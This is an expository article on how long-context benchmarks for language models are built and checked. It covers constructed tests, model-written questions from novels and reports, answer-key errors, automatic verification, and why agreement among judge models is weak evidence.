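ATLAS does not test summarising, although it is one of the most obvious uses for a long context window. Huang and colleagues left it out because they found no reliable way to grade summaries. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L are too weak, and a judge model's grades can change when its developer updates it. A program that builds an input can record which facts the input contains, but not which of them a good summary should mention.

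The StateBench results from November 2026 include newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well at the two easier levels, but their scores fell to chance at the two harder ones once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, although Claude Opus 5.5 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. A model that could write and run a short program would probably solve every level, so these results are best read as a limit on what the models can work out without running code.

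### Whether the scores carry over to real reading

The main objection to constructed tests is that a good score doesn't show that a model can read. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.2% on RULER but only 40.2% on NoCha, whose claims about novels come from people who had read the books.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a model has to label both claims in a NoCha pair correctly to score. But the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap. If GPT-4 Turbo got 40.2% of the pairs right, it labelled at most 70.1% of the individual claims correctly, and that assumes it got one claim right in each of the remaining pairs. Guessing would get 50% of the individual claims right, but almost none of the answers on RULER, where the answer is often a seven-digit number.

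In the broader comparison that ATLAS allows, foundational and practical scores had a correlation of 0.78 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which means they shared 61% of their variance. Some models still ranked very differently on the two kinds of test. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the foundational tests and sixth on the practical ones, and GPT-5.2 ranked third and 12th. Code scores were almost unrelated to retrieval scores (a rank correlation of 0.07).

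This is weaker evidence about real reading than it may seem, because most of the practical tests also have constructed inputs or ready-made answers. The holistic group is a better comparison because 503 of its 603 questions are human-written questions from LongBench v2. In the published scores, the correlation between the foundational and holistic results is 0.83, or 69% shared variance. So the artificial tests predicted performance on mostly human-written questions at least as well as on the practical tasks.

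Much of that agreement probably reflects general ability, since strong models tend to beat weak ones at everything. For any one model, the foundational score is a poor predictor of the holistic score. Kimi-Linear, a smaller model from Moonshot AI, scored 63.5 on the foundational tests, slightly above Kimi K2.6's 60.3. On the holistic questions it scored 29.4, the lowest of all 26 models, while Kimi K2.6 scored 66.0.

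The design of the artificial text also seems to matter. Yang and colleagues compared LongBioBench with RULER and with HELMET, a collection that includes more realistic tasks. LongBioBench's scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET's but only 0.559 with RULER's, so two constructed tests can rate the same models quite differently. The HELMET correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 12 models, and neither figure measures how closely RULER tracks HELMET. Still, finding one biography among thousands is plausibly closer to real work than finding a magic number in an essay.

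Supporters of constructed tests answer the objection well by pointing out that these tests can show why a model fails. When a model mislabels a claim about a novel, a tester can rarely tell whether it missed the passage, misunderstood it or failed to connect it with another. LongBioBench's reasoning questions build on a task that only requires the model to find several facts. Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 were more reliable at finding two people's ages than at reasoning with them. Three scored over 85% on finding and understanding facts, but none scored above 66.5% on reasoning.

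Kinderman and colleagues traced some errors to a different cause, irrelevant text. They used NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the planted fact share no keywords. One model answered 1.0% of the questions correctly at 128,000 tokens. When their system gave the model only the passages most likely to be relevant, accuracy rose to 24.8%, but the model still got most questions wrong.

Failure on a controlled test matters only if real tasks make the same demands. StateBench checked this for code by counting the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. The median was 8% of steps at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones. Functions from CRUXEval, a test of understanding Python code, clustered at both extremes. So at least some ordinary code requires the kind of tracking that current models fail at. It is less clear how often novels or contracts require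 it.

### How a computed key can still be wrong

A program that generates a test calculates the answer to the problem its author had in mind, but the text may describe a different problem. If a line reads "Ana gives Ben the coin for the lamp" and Ben has already lost the lamp, the program may move the coin to Ben anyway, while a sensible reader would conclude that the exchange did not happen. The answer key then does not match the text in any item that contains such a line, no matter how many items the program generates.

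The wording of a problem can change what a test measures, even when the wording is clear. StateBench presents each problem in six formats, including one that imitates RULER and another that describes entries in a spreadsheet. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own blog, tried 76 of the easiest problems on small public models. SmolLM2-135M solved 85% in the RULER format and 25% in the spreadsheet format, where guessing would give 20%. A larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 100% and 88%. The problems and answers were identical, so a tester who used only the spreadsheet format would have concluded that the smallest model couldn't remember a value. StateBench reports the same effect in its own models. For models without task-specific training, its main chart shows the best result from the six formats, which makes those models look better than a typical format would.

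Shortcuts make a test too easy. Yang and colleagues found that models retrieve numbers more easily than other facts and that, when the task is difficult, they more easily find a planted sentence if its subject differs from that of the surrounding text. Some models did better at calculating the difference between two ages than at retrieving several ordinary attributes. Checking answers against a correct key doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because a model that takes one still answers correctly.

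Random choices can produce accidental duplicates. If a program picks names at random from a million combinations of 100 first names, 100 middle names and 100 surnames, a text with 2,000 people has an 86% chance of including at least two who share a full name. Any particular person has only a 0.2% chance of sharing one, so duplicates would affect few questions about a single person. But if a question asked how many different people appear, the answer key would usually be wrong, unless the program counted names instead of biographies. The program can prevent this by rejecting any name it has already used. Some questions also have several correct answers. If a question asks for two people whose ages differ by four years, a text with hundreds of people will contain many such pairs, and the grading program has to accept all of them.

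Finally, the program may have a bug. An example in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* assigns values to five variables. Following its instructions gives 10, 59, 38, 11 and 59, but the printed key is 9, 58, 37, 10 and 58, one too low each time. The key is correct for the same problem in the spreadsheet format. The error may affect only the printed example. Foma compared the released keys at the easiest level with the first value of each variable and found no errors in 4,770 checks, but unlike the faulty example, that level involves no swaps. A person can find such an error in a minute by tracing a short item by hand. For an item with 64,000 changes, the practical check is a second program, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

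## Questions written by models from real documents

A program that generates a text can also record the answers to questions about it. Nobody has such a record for a novel or a set of company reports, so testers who want many questions about real documents now ask a language model to write the questions and answer keys, at a few cents per question.

The most direct method is to give a model the whole text and ask for hard questions. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) point out in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* that a model that writes a problem and then solves it can only produce problems it is able to solve. If the question is too hard for the model, its answer key is likely to be wrong. Most pipelines avoid this by making the writer's task easier than the test-taker's, for example by letting the writer work from an outline while the tested model has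 to read the whole book.

### Writing claims from chapter outlines

Pham and colleagues built CLIPPER in 2025, mainly to produce training data. Its items are pairs of true and false claims about novels, scored as in NoCha. The 479 books are out of copyright and average 90,437 tokens, with none over 128,000.

Pham and colleagues first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of claims directly from a whole book, with explanations that cited the relevant chapters. They didn't ask it to check the claims afterwards, because that would have been much the same task as NoCha, on which it scored only 40.3%.

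CLIPPER replaces the book with something shorter:

1. Claude reads one chapter at a time and writes an outline, with a one-sentence synopsis, up to seven major events and a list of characters. The outlines for a book average 8,745 tokens, about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o also summarises the whole book in about 600 tokens.
2. Claude picks two or three related events from the outlines, combines them in a true claim, and changes one detail to make the false claim. For "book-level" claims the events come from at least two chapters, and for "chapter-level" claims from one.
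3. A model finds claims that repeat each other. This step removed 59.4% of the original claims.
4. GPT-4o checks every part of each remaining claim against the outlines. This removed another 2.4%.

The last step is easy because one chapter's outline is only about 380 tokens long. Pham and colleagues reviewed 72 pairs and disputed one verdict, in which GPT-4o had accepted a claim they found too subjective.

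They then checked claims about six books that the annotator knew well, including *Frankenstein* and *Alice in Wonderland*. Only 26.9% of the claims written from the whole book were free of errors, compared with 83.3% of those written from outlines.

| Type of error | From the whole book (52 claims) | From outlines (66 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid: the claim is wrong about the book, or the true and false versions don't form a proper pair | 11.5% | 9.1% |
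| Misattributed: the explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Explicit reference: the claim names a chapter or quotes the text | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Duplicate of another claim | 17.3% | 3.0% |

The rate of invalid claims, in the first row, matters most for a test, and it hardly changed. Each sample had six invalid claims, so the difference in percentages could easily be chance. With only 66 claims checked, the true rate for outlines could be from about 4% to 18%. The big improvements are in errors that do less harm to a test. A misattributed claim has a faulty explanation but a correct answer key. Duplicates and explicit references make a test narrower or easier, but they don't make its answer keys wrong.

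One of the invalid claims, about *Anne of the Island*, is that Anne rejects three marriage proposals because she doesn't love the men. Claude wrote it as a false claim, but Pham and colleagues judged it partly true, since Anne either didn't love them or wasn't yet aware of her feelings. An outline doesn't help much with an error like this, because the hard part is interpreting the event rather than finding it.

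Writing claims with a model costs $0.05 per claim from outlines and $0.07 from whole books. The 19,000 claims in CLIPPER would cost about $1,000 from outlines or $1,330 from whole books, compared with $32,000 if people wrote them at NoCha's rate of $1.70 per claim.

These error rates come from a 2024 model. Current models are much better at reading novels and would probably write fewer invalid claims from a whole book. But testing current models also requires harder questions, and questions at the limit of what the model writing them can answer can again be invalid.

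### What an outline leaves out

Models find these claims easier than NoCha's. The main reason Pham and colleagues give is that a model writing from an outline can ask only about what the outline contains. The wording of the claims doesn't seem to reveal the answers. Without the book or its title, none of the three models they tested scored above 25.2%, about the level of guessing, even after training on similar claims.

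Outlines are also a poor basis for counting events or claiming that something never happens. Suppose the novel about the village doctor, Pell, mentions seven patients' deaths, two of them in half a sentence, and the outlines list only five. A model asked to count the deaths from the outlines would give "five" as the correct answer, and a check against the same outlines would confirm it. CLIPPER avoids this problem by not asking such questions. Each of its claims rests on two or three events, so even a book-level claim depends on only a few passages.

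Longer texts bring back the original difficulty, because at CLIPPER's rate of compression the outlines for a million-token text would total about 97,000 tokens, more than the average book in the collection. A model could summarise the outlines again, but this would lose more of the detail that makes questions hard.

### Labelling small chunks and merging the results

Some questions require a little information from every page, and for these a model can label one page at a time. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) designed *ETHIC* so that answering its questions would require nearly all of the input. To measure this, they cut each text into chunks of up to 512 tokens and asked GPT-4o whether each chunk was needed to answer the question. The share of needed chunks, which they call information coverage, averaged 91% in ETHIC and between 9.6% and 56.1% in six earlier tests.

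ETHIC's simplest task is to list the name of every character in a novel. To make the answer key, a program cuts the novel into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, GPT-4o lists the names in each chunk, and the program merges the lists and removes duplicates. The tested model gets the same instruction but with the whole novel at once. Similar tasks ask for people's names in parliamentary debates, numbers of patients in medical studies and citation numbers in legal cases.

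Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 100 chunks from each of the four fields. They used the F1 score, which falls when labels are missing or wrong ones are added. The table shows this score alongside GPT-4o's score when it did the task on whole inputs.

| Field | GPT-4o labelling chunks | GPT-4o reading the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 96.5% | 54.4% |
| Debates | 99.0% | 69.6% |
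| Medicine | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| Law | 95.2% | 11.7% |

The model and instruction are the same in both columns, so the comparison is good evidence that a model can write reliable answer keys for a test it would fail.

At first, Lee and colleagues also told GPT-4o to review its own labels. They dropped this step because the model often rejected correct labels. They don't give numbers for how often this happened.

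The F1 scores are for single chunks, and merging the lists changes the errors. If GPT-4o misses a character's name in one chunk, it will usually catch the name in another, so merging repairs many omissions. But merging doesn't remove wrong additions. The average novel in this task has 76,812 tokens, or about 75 chunks. If one chunk in 20 added a word that isn't a name, the finished key would contain about four wrong entries, and the key for a million-token text would contain about 49.

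Merging also works only when the chunks can be labelled independently. A death in chapter 3 that the family mourns in chapter 9 might be counted twice, because a model that sees one chunk at a time can't tell that both passages concern the same patient. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for single words. They split "Margaret Pell" into "Margaret" and "Pell", so nobody has to decide which Pell a passage refers to. The method can't produce an answer key for "Who forged the letter?", because the chunk with the false confession would yield the wrong name and contain nothing to reveal the mistake. In 2024, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to preserve connections between passages by giving a model the characters and other entities in a story, along with the chain of references to each.

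### Turning documents into a table

Questions that compare many documents can have reliable answer keys if the documents contain the same kinds of facts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this to build Loong, a test of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese, in *Leave No Document Behind*. Each question comes with about 11 financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and the inputs are up to 250,000 tokens long.

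For the financial reports, people first chose hundreds of attributes that cover the important information. GPT-4o then extracted the value of each attribute from the reports, producing something like a table. A question such as "Which of these companies had the highest revenue?" can be answered from one column. Some questions came from templates, and GPT-4o wrote others from the extracted values. For legal cases and papers, Wang and colleagues used existing labels, such as a court website's classification of cases and the papers' citation records.

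Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o give evidence from the text for each label, which they say improved accuracy significantly. The model then reread the original text to correct its labels, and experts in each field checked the questions. They selected the final 1,600 questions from a pool of 2,814, partly to balance the types and lengths. They describe this quality control but give no error rate for the finished answer keys. They list its cost as a limitation, because the experts had to search for evidence in inputs averaging up to 110,000 tokens.

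Self-review was useful in Loong but harmful in ETHIC. One possible reason is that a model may review its work more reliably when it has the evidence at hand. Another is that in Loong people could catch a correct label that the model had rejected. Neither team published a comparison that would show why the results differed.

A table is the best of these sources for counting and ranking, because a program can compute the answer exactly once the values are right. It can also support some claims that something never happens, such as that none of the companies made a loss. But it can't provide questions about an attribute nobody listed, or about how one report's argument differs from another's. One misread figure would also affect every question that uses it. And although a model has to consult every document, it needs only a small part of each. By Lee and colleagues' measure, Loong's information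 coverage is 14.4%.

### Questions tied to a quotation

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that makes a test from any documents a user supplies. It splits each document into chunks, and a model summarises the whole document. Several models then write questions from a chunk and the summary, which helps when the chunk means little on its own, such as a table of figures. The models support each answer with exact quotations from the chunk, so a program can check that the evidence exists.

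For each quotation, a program finds the most similar stretch of the chunk and calculates

similarity = 2 × length of the matching text / (length of the quotation + length of the stretch)

The score is 1 for a perfect match. YourBench keeps a question if the average score of its quotations is above 0.85. This removes invented quotations but allows small differences in punctuation or wording. A real quotation passes even if it doesn't support the answer.

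Twenty annotators checked 2,000 of the questions, with three people rating each one, and found about 85% valid. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote valid questions 96% of the time, but its questions were the least varied of any model's. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. DeepSeek V3 came close to the best on both validity and variety, with 90% of its questions valid.

"Valid" here means the question is clear, sensible and answerable from the chunk and summary. None of these criteria directly measures whether the answer key is right, so the share of wrong keys could be higher or lower than 15%. The annotators also saw the chunk rather than the whole document, so they couldn't have noticed if a later page contradicted the answer.

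Shashidhar and colleagues also used YourBench to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject and for less than $15 of computing. Averaged over the subjects, eight models ranked in the same order on the imitation as on the original. But the models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.6 points of each other on the generated questions, so another sample could easily have reordered them. Across all 56 individual combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. MMLU also tests knowledge rather than the reading of long documents, so the result doesn't show that YourBench's questions correctly rank models on how well they read long documents.

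Questions based on quotations can draw on several passages. In *CoverSynth* (2026), a planning step looks for groups of two to four passages that a reader needs together to answer a question, and a program exports the question only if it can find the exact quotations in the document. But no quotation can show that something never happens, such as a character finding out who forged a letter. And when a question asks for a count, a program that checks quotations can't detect an instance that was left out.

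### Writing the documents to fit the answer

Patel and colleagues get a reliable answer key by generating documents instead of using real ones. Their method, CHASE, starts with an answer and builds the text around it, as constructed tests do, but has models write the text so that it resembles ordinary documents.

In one example, the imagined user is a graduate student in New York who wants to know how to refuse a rent increase. GPT-4o writes the question, an answer with several points, and outlines of the documents that will contain those points. It also writes four similar questions and answers as distractions, including a question about how to raise the rent when subletting. Then it writes all the documents. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks that the distractions don't help answer the original question, that every point of the answer appears in the documents, and that no document adds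 another relevant point.

This produced 671 questions for about $100. Patel and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found six errors. Checking them was much easier than checking questions about a novel, because each input averages only 6,000 tokens, split among about 11 documents.

Starting from the answer made the questions harder for the model that wrote them. GPT-4o scored 55.3% on the finished test, but 78% on questions it wrote when asked directly for difficult ones. Both sets went through the same filter, which discards some of the questions a weaker model can answer. Patel and colleagues checked both methods by hand only on math problems, and found errors in 34 of 100 problems written directly and in seven of 100 from CHASE.

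CHASE can include questions that require every point on a subject, because the plan lists them all before the documents are written. However, GPT-4o might add another point by accident, and the checker might miss it. If this happened in one document in 1,000, an input of 11 documents would have about a 1% chance of an incomplete answer key. An input of a million tokens would need about 1,800 documents of the same length, and the chance would be over 80%. To make inputs longer, Patel and colleagues instead added documents from other items, which are less likely to be relevant.

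*LongZero* (2026) makes training data in the same order. A model first writes a short specification with the questions, supporting facts and answers, then expands it into long documents of different genres. A program keeps a question only if its answer, or another name for it, appears in the expanded text. This check catches a fact that the model dropped or changed during the expansion, but not a contradiction that it added. It would also reject most questions about how many times something occurs or whether it is absent, because the documents rarely state such answers outright.

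### Real texts of up to a million tokens

Researchers still usually reach a million tokens by adding text to a question about a few passages. When Kinderman and colleagues lengthened their inputs, they kept each piece of evidence at the same relative position, so only the amount of surrounding text changed. This isolates the effect of length, but answering the question still requires only a few passages rather than the whole input.

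For famous books, question writers can use summaries that people have already made. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) describes how the question writers for NarrativeQA (2018) worked from human summaries of whole stories, while the tested model had to find the answers in the full text. The dataset has 46,675 human-written questions about 1,572 books and film scripts.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated the question writing and applied it to much longer books. It used 103 English and Chinese novels with an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. For each section of a plot summary, a model writes several search queries, and a program finds the three most relevant passages in the novel for each query. DeepSeek-R1 then writes questions and answers from the summary and the passages, while the tested model gets only the novel. The summary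 gives DeepSeek-R1 an overview of the plot and the passages provide details, so it doesn't have to read the whole novel.

This method produced 11,584 questions, and filtering left 1,124. Most of the others were removed because models could answer them from memory. Of the remaining questions, 321 are about 21 novels of 512,000 to a million tokens. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% across all lengths and did about as well on the longest novels as on shorter ones.

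The researchers checked 100 questions and found 95 fully correct, which suggests an error rate between 2% and 11%. Reading the average English novel in the set would take about 12 hours, so the checkers probably looked up the relevant passages instead. If so, they would have missed most errors that depend on a distant chapter.

*LongNovel* (2026) gives the question-writing model an even smaller job. That model changes some of the details in a summary written by a person, and the tested model has to find the errors by comparing the summary with the novel. The question-writing model only has to make a true sentence false, which is easier than establishing what is true. The longest inputs are 100,000 tokens, but the method allows longer ones.

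All of these methods need a good human summary, which exists for well-known novels but rarely for a code repository or a month of agent logs. Du and colleagues suggest that other outside sources could serve the same purpose for code and films. Even for novels, the questions cover only what the summary includes. The summary may also be wrong, and SagaScale's pipeline may miss the error because it checks each answer by searching the web, where a mistake in a Wikipedia article may already have spread to other sites.

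## Automatic checks on generated questions and answers

People checking generated questions by hand have typically found that 5% to 15% are faulty, even after the pipeline has discarded those it identified as bad. To lower that share, most pipelines run several automatic checks, each for a different fault. Most of these checks depend on a model's judgement, so they can miss the same things the question writer missed.

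### Checking the evidence

The check that takes the least compute is YourBench's, which searches the source for the quotations cited in support of an answer. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) describes a pipeline that also requires exact quotations, one to three per question. The search catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the answer. For example, a line praising the handwriting of Pell's sister would pass as proof that she forged the letter.

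A model can catch that error by answering the question from the cited evidence alone. In the pipeline of *Copy Less, Ground More*, the question writer sees one to three chunks of a long document. A model then answers the new question from the same chunks, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers match. *CiteVQA* (2026) describes a similar step for questions about documents with text and images. The model would still accept "Pell's sister" because of the false confession in chapter 12, as would a reviewer who reads only the evidence span.

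The checker needs the whole book to catch the false confession. The pipeline in *GoLongRL* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the full document with each question and answer, and prompts it to check whether the text supports that answer and no other. This is easier than the tested model's task because the checker is given the answer to look for. But if it misses chapter 40, it will approve the wrong answer. Checkers also make mistakes in both directions: CLIPPER's filter left invalid claims in place, and ETHIC's self-review rejected correct labels.

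### Tracing each sentence of an answer

A long answer can mix correct sentences with unfounded ones, which a single verdict on the whole answer would hide. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a graph linking each sentence of an answer to its evidence. Each reasoning step in the graph leads from evidence spans or earlier answer sentences to one new sentence. The tool also lists the separate things the question asks for, called information points.

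A program calculates four measures from the graph:

- Breadth, B = |E|, is the number of different evidence spans E that the answer uses.
- Depth, P = max len(v), is the number of steps in the longest path from the evidence to a sentence v that directly answers the question. Steps that only reword their input don't count.
- Correctness, R = Σ σ(s) / |S|, is the share of the steps S that follow from their inputs. For each step s, σ(s) is 1 if it follows and 0 if it doesn't.
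- Completeness, C = Σ cov(q) / L, is the share of the L information points that the answer covers. For each point q, cov(q) is 1 if a sentence connected to the evidence answers it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is "Who forged the letter, and why?" and the answer is "Pell's sister confesses to the forgery. She was abroad when the letter was posted. The forger was therefore her son." The answer's first two sentences reword two passages of the novel, and the third draws a conclusion from them. Breadth is 2 and depth is 1. Correctness is 2/3, because the sister's absence may clear her but isn't evidence against her son. Completeness is 1/2, because the answer gives no motive. The son did forge the letter, so a conclusion can be right even when the step leading to it is unsupported.

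To build the graph, a program cuts the document into chunks of up to 1,200 characters and numbers the sentences. A model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lists the information points without being given the answer, so the answer can't influence them. The model then searches every chunk for evidence and returns only sentence numbers, which the program uses to copy the text. Next, the model connects the evidence and the answer sentences, and a program rejects graphs with faults such as circular reasoning. Finally, the model judges each step and each information point separately.

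This takes about 100 model calls per sample, mostly to search the chunks. Each chunk is roughly 270 tokens long, so a sample with a million-token input would take well over 3,000 calls.

Chen and colleagues applied the tool to about 1,000 samples from each of seven datasets used to train models on long inputs. They compared the number of chunks that supplied evidence with the total number in the document, both on a logarithmic scale, and found a slope (elasticity) of 0.150. A slope of 1 would mean that evidence grew in proportion to length, but at 0.150 a document ten times as long supplies only about 40% more evidence chunks (10^0.150 = 1.41). In 43.4% of the samples, the answer contained no intermediate reasoning. Of all reasoning steps, 23.3% were unsupported, and 43.8% of the samples had every step supported.

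Two doctoral students audited 346 samples, checking each piece of evidence and each step. The table shows how often the stricter auditor found the tool's value right or only slightly off, and how often the two auditors agreed on whether it was that close.

| Measure | Right or slightly off | Agreement between auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Depth | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Correctness | 89.6% | 90.8% |
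| Completeness | 98.0% | 98.0% |

On individual steps, the auditor and the tool agreed 92.8% of the time. Correctness scores are less reliable because a typical sample has six steps, so a few disagreements can add up. When the auditors also had to distinguish exact matches from small deviations, they agreed on correctness only 67.1% of the time, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as support. The auditors also worked from the graph the model had built, so they could easily miss evidence the model never found.

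These figures describe training data. The 23.3% does not estimate how many answer keys in tests are wrong, because a key is often just a name or a number, which a model can get right despite poor reasoning. But a tester who publishes a model's explanations along with the keys can expect some of the explanations to be faulty.

The result on length matters more for tests, because many test builders also give a model a document and ask for questions. Unless the pipeline prevents it, questions generated from a longer document will probably rely on nearly the same amount of evidence, surrounded by more unused text. The samples in six of the seven datasets average under 23,000 tokens, so the slope may differ at a million tokens. A tester can measure it directly by running such a tool on the finished questions.

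An answer can omit facts even when its graph is perfect. Suppose the question is "How many patients does Pell lose?" and the novel contains seven deaths, but the answer lists only five, with good evidence for each. Correctness and completeness are both 1. The tool may well find the other two deaths, since it searches the chunks for passages that respond to the question as well as ones that support the answer. But it discards passages that support no sentence of the answer, to avoid inflating breadth. A tester checking answer keys could list those passages for review instead.

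Chen and colleagues also used the tool to improve generated answers. When an answer failed on correctness or completeness, the model that wrote it received the list of faults and tried again, up to three times. This raised the share of answers that passed from 87.5% to 99.2%. The same tool judged the original and revised answers, so some revisions may have passed without fixing the fault.

### Solving the question in two ways

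When the answer to a question can be calculated, a pipeline can check it by computing it in two ways. *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called π² that does this. The pipeline starts from a table in a Wikipedia article and sometimes adds columns from linked articles. One question asks which Player of the Match winner in round 4 of the 2026 Six Nations rugby championship had played the most international matches. A model writes the question and an SQL database query that computes the answer. It then writes a separate solution in Python, and the pipeline keeps the question only if another model call judges that the two results match. The tested model receives the articles instead of the table.

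This produced 1,172 questions. Do and colleagues reviewed 250 of them against Wikipedia and other websites. They left 209 unchanged, revised the question or answer in 19, and discarded 22 that they would have had to largely rebuild. So 41 of the 250 (16%) passed the double calculation but failed human review. They chose complex questions for this review, so the rate for the whole set may be lower. The 16% also includes questions with other faults, such as unclear wording, so the share with wrong answers is smaller.

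Calculating an answer with two programs is good at catching programming mistakes, such as a query that omits the filter by round, but it can't catch a mistake in the table both programs read. If a column lists a player's matches up to today and the question is about matches up to the tournament, both programs will return the same wrong player. In π², the same model writes both programs, so it may also misread an ambiguous question the same way twice.

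Patel and colleagues used a similar check for the coding problems in CHASE. The model that wrote a solution also wrote test code that implemented the same logic separately, and the pipeline discarded the problem if the results differed. Patel and colleagues manually reviewed 100 finished problems and found three errors.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Many answers cannot be calculated a second way, so pipelines use several models to check them. In *SciLENS* (2026), which describes a system for answering scientific questions, a program picks four models at random from a pool of twenty. Each model searches for evidence and judges whether the answer is correct and unique, and all four must accept it.

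Models often make the same mistakes, so requiring all four to accept an answer screens out fewer wrong answers than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, if each model accepted one wrong answer in ten, all four would accept only one in 10,000. For CHASE's math problems, Patel and colleagues required two models from different developers to reach the recorded answer independently at every stage, yet the finished set still had the seven errors in 100 problems mentioned earlier.

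*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs were different. This suggests that shared errors won't disappear as models improve.

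In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the shared mistakes in these studies may be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

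Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. At the same correlation, a panel of four like the one in *SciLENS* would be worth 1.8 votes. Two thirds of Kohli's items came from those on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, so the correlation may be lower for questions with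 plain factual answers.

Choosing checkers from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the two models would both accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With those correlations, the two models would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. Halving both error rates to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the 4.2%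 to 2.0%, so a tester usually gains more from a better checker than from a less similar one. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on short factual claims, pairing models across families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Another check needs no answer key. A tester gives the models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Pell finds out who forged the letter" and "Pell never finds out who forged the letter". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This check suits tests made of true and false claims, but it misses cases where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

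Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

Agreement among models is more useful when their shared answer differs from the answer key. Patel and colleagues suggest using a group of models that took no part in writing a math problem, and discarding the problem if most of them agree on an answer other than the key. They suggest that a person review problems on which every model's answer differs from the key and from the other models' answers. Models that agree could still all be wrong, so a tester who has the resources should also review the problems marked for discarding.

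### Answering with some or all of the text removed

A pipeline removes questions that test memory instead of reading by asking a model each question without the document and discarding those the model answers correctly. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test with professional documents of up to 2,303 pages, uses this step to remove both these questions and those whose wording gives away the answer. The step removed more candidate questions than any of the test's other filters.

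Whether a question passes the check depends on which model takes it, since another model may remember more. The check also can't rule out the help from memory that Karpinska and colleagues warned of, because that help may appear only once the model sees the text. With four-option questions, the check will discard some sound questions that no model has memorised, because a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

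Removing part of the text shows whether a question needs several passages. The pipeline for *XL-DocBench* picks several chapters or sections and asks a model to write a question that needs all of them. It then removes one section at a time and asks a judge model whether the rest is enough to answer. If it is, the question fails. *CiteVQA* describes a similar check that removes individual pieces of evidence and discards questions for which no single piece is crucial.

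This check catches some questions that only seem to need the whole document, but it misses many others. For *XL-DocBench*, the pipeline proposed an average of 9.1 evidence pages per question, while the experts who later checked the finished questions marked an average of 2.3. A single page was enough for 27% of the questions. One reason is that the automatic check works with whole sections, and a section may be necessary because of one sentence. The check also tests only the sections that the pipeline selected. For example, a question might compare sales figures from two chapters of an annual report when a summary on page 3 already makes the comparison. If the pipeline selected the two chapters but not the summary, the question will seem to need both chapters, because removing either one from the selection makes it unanswerable.

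Checking whether the answer changes when a section is removed can't confirm a count or an absence. If the selected chapters contain only five of a book's seven deaths, removing a chapter that contains a death still changes the count, so the question passes even though its answer key, five, is wrong.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Test builders also discard easy questions, because ones that every model answers correctly don't help rank the models. LongBench v2 does this with its three-model filter, and *LongBench Pro* (2026) normally drops a question if all five of its models answer it correctly. These filters also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because correct replies to those questions are marked wrong, which makes the questions look hard.

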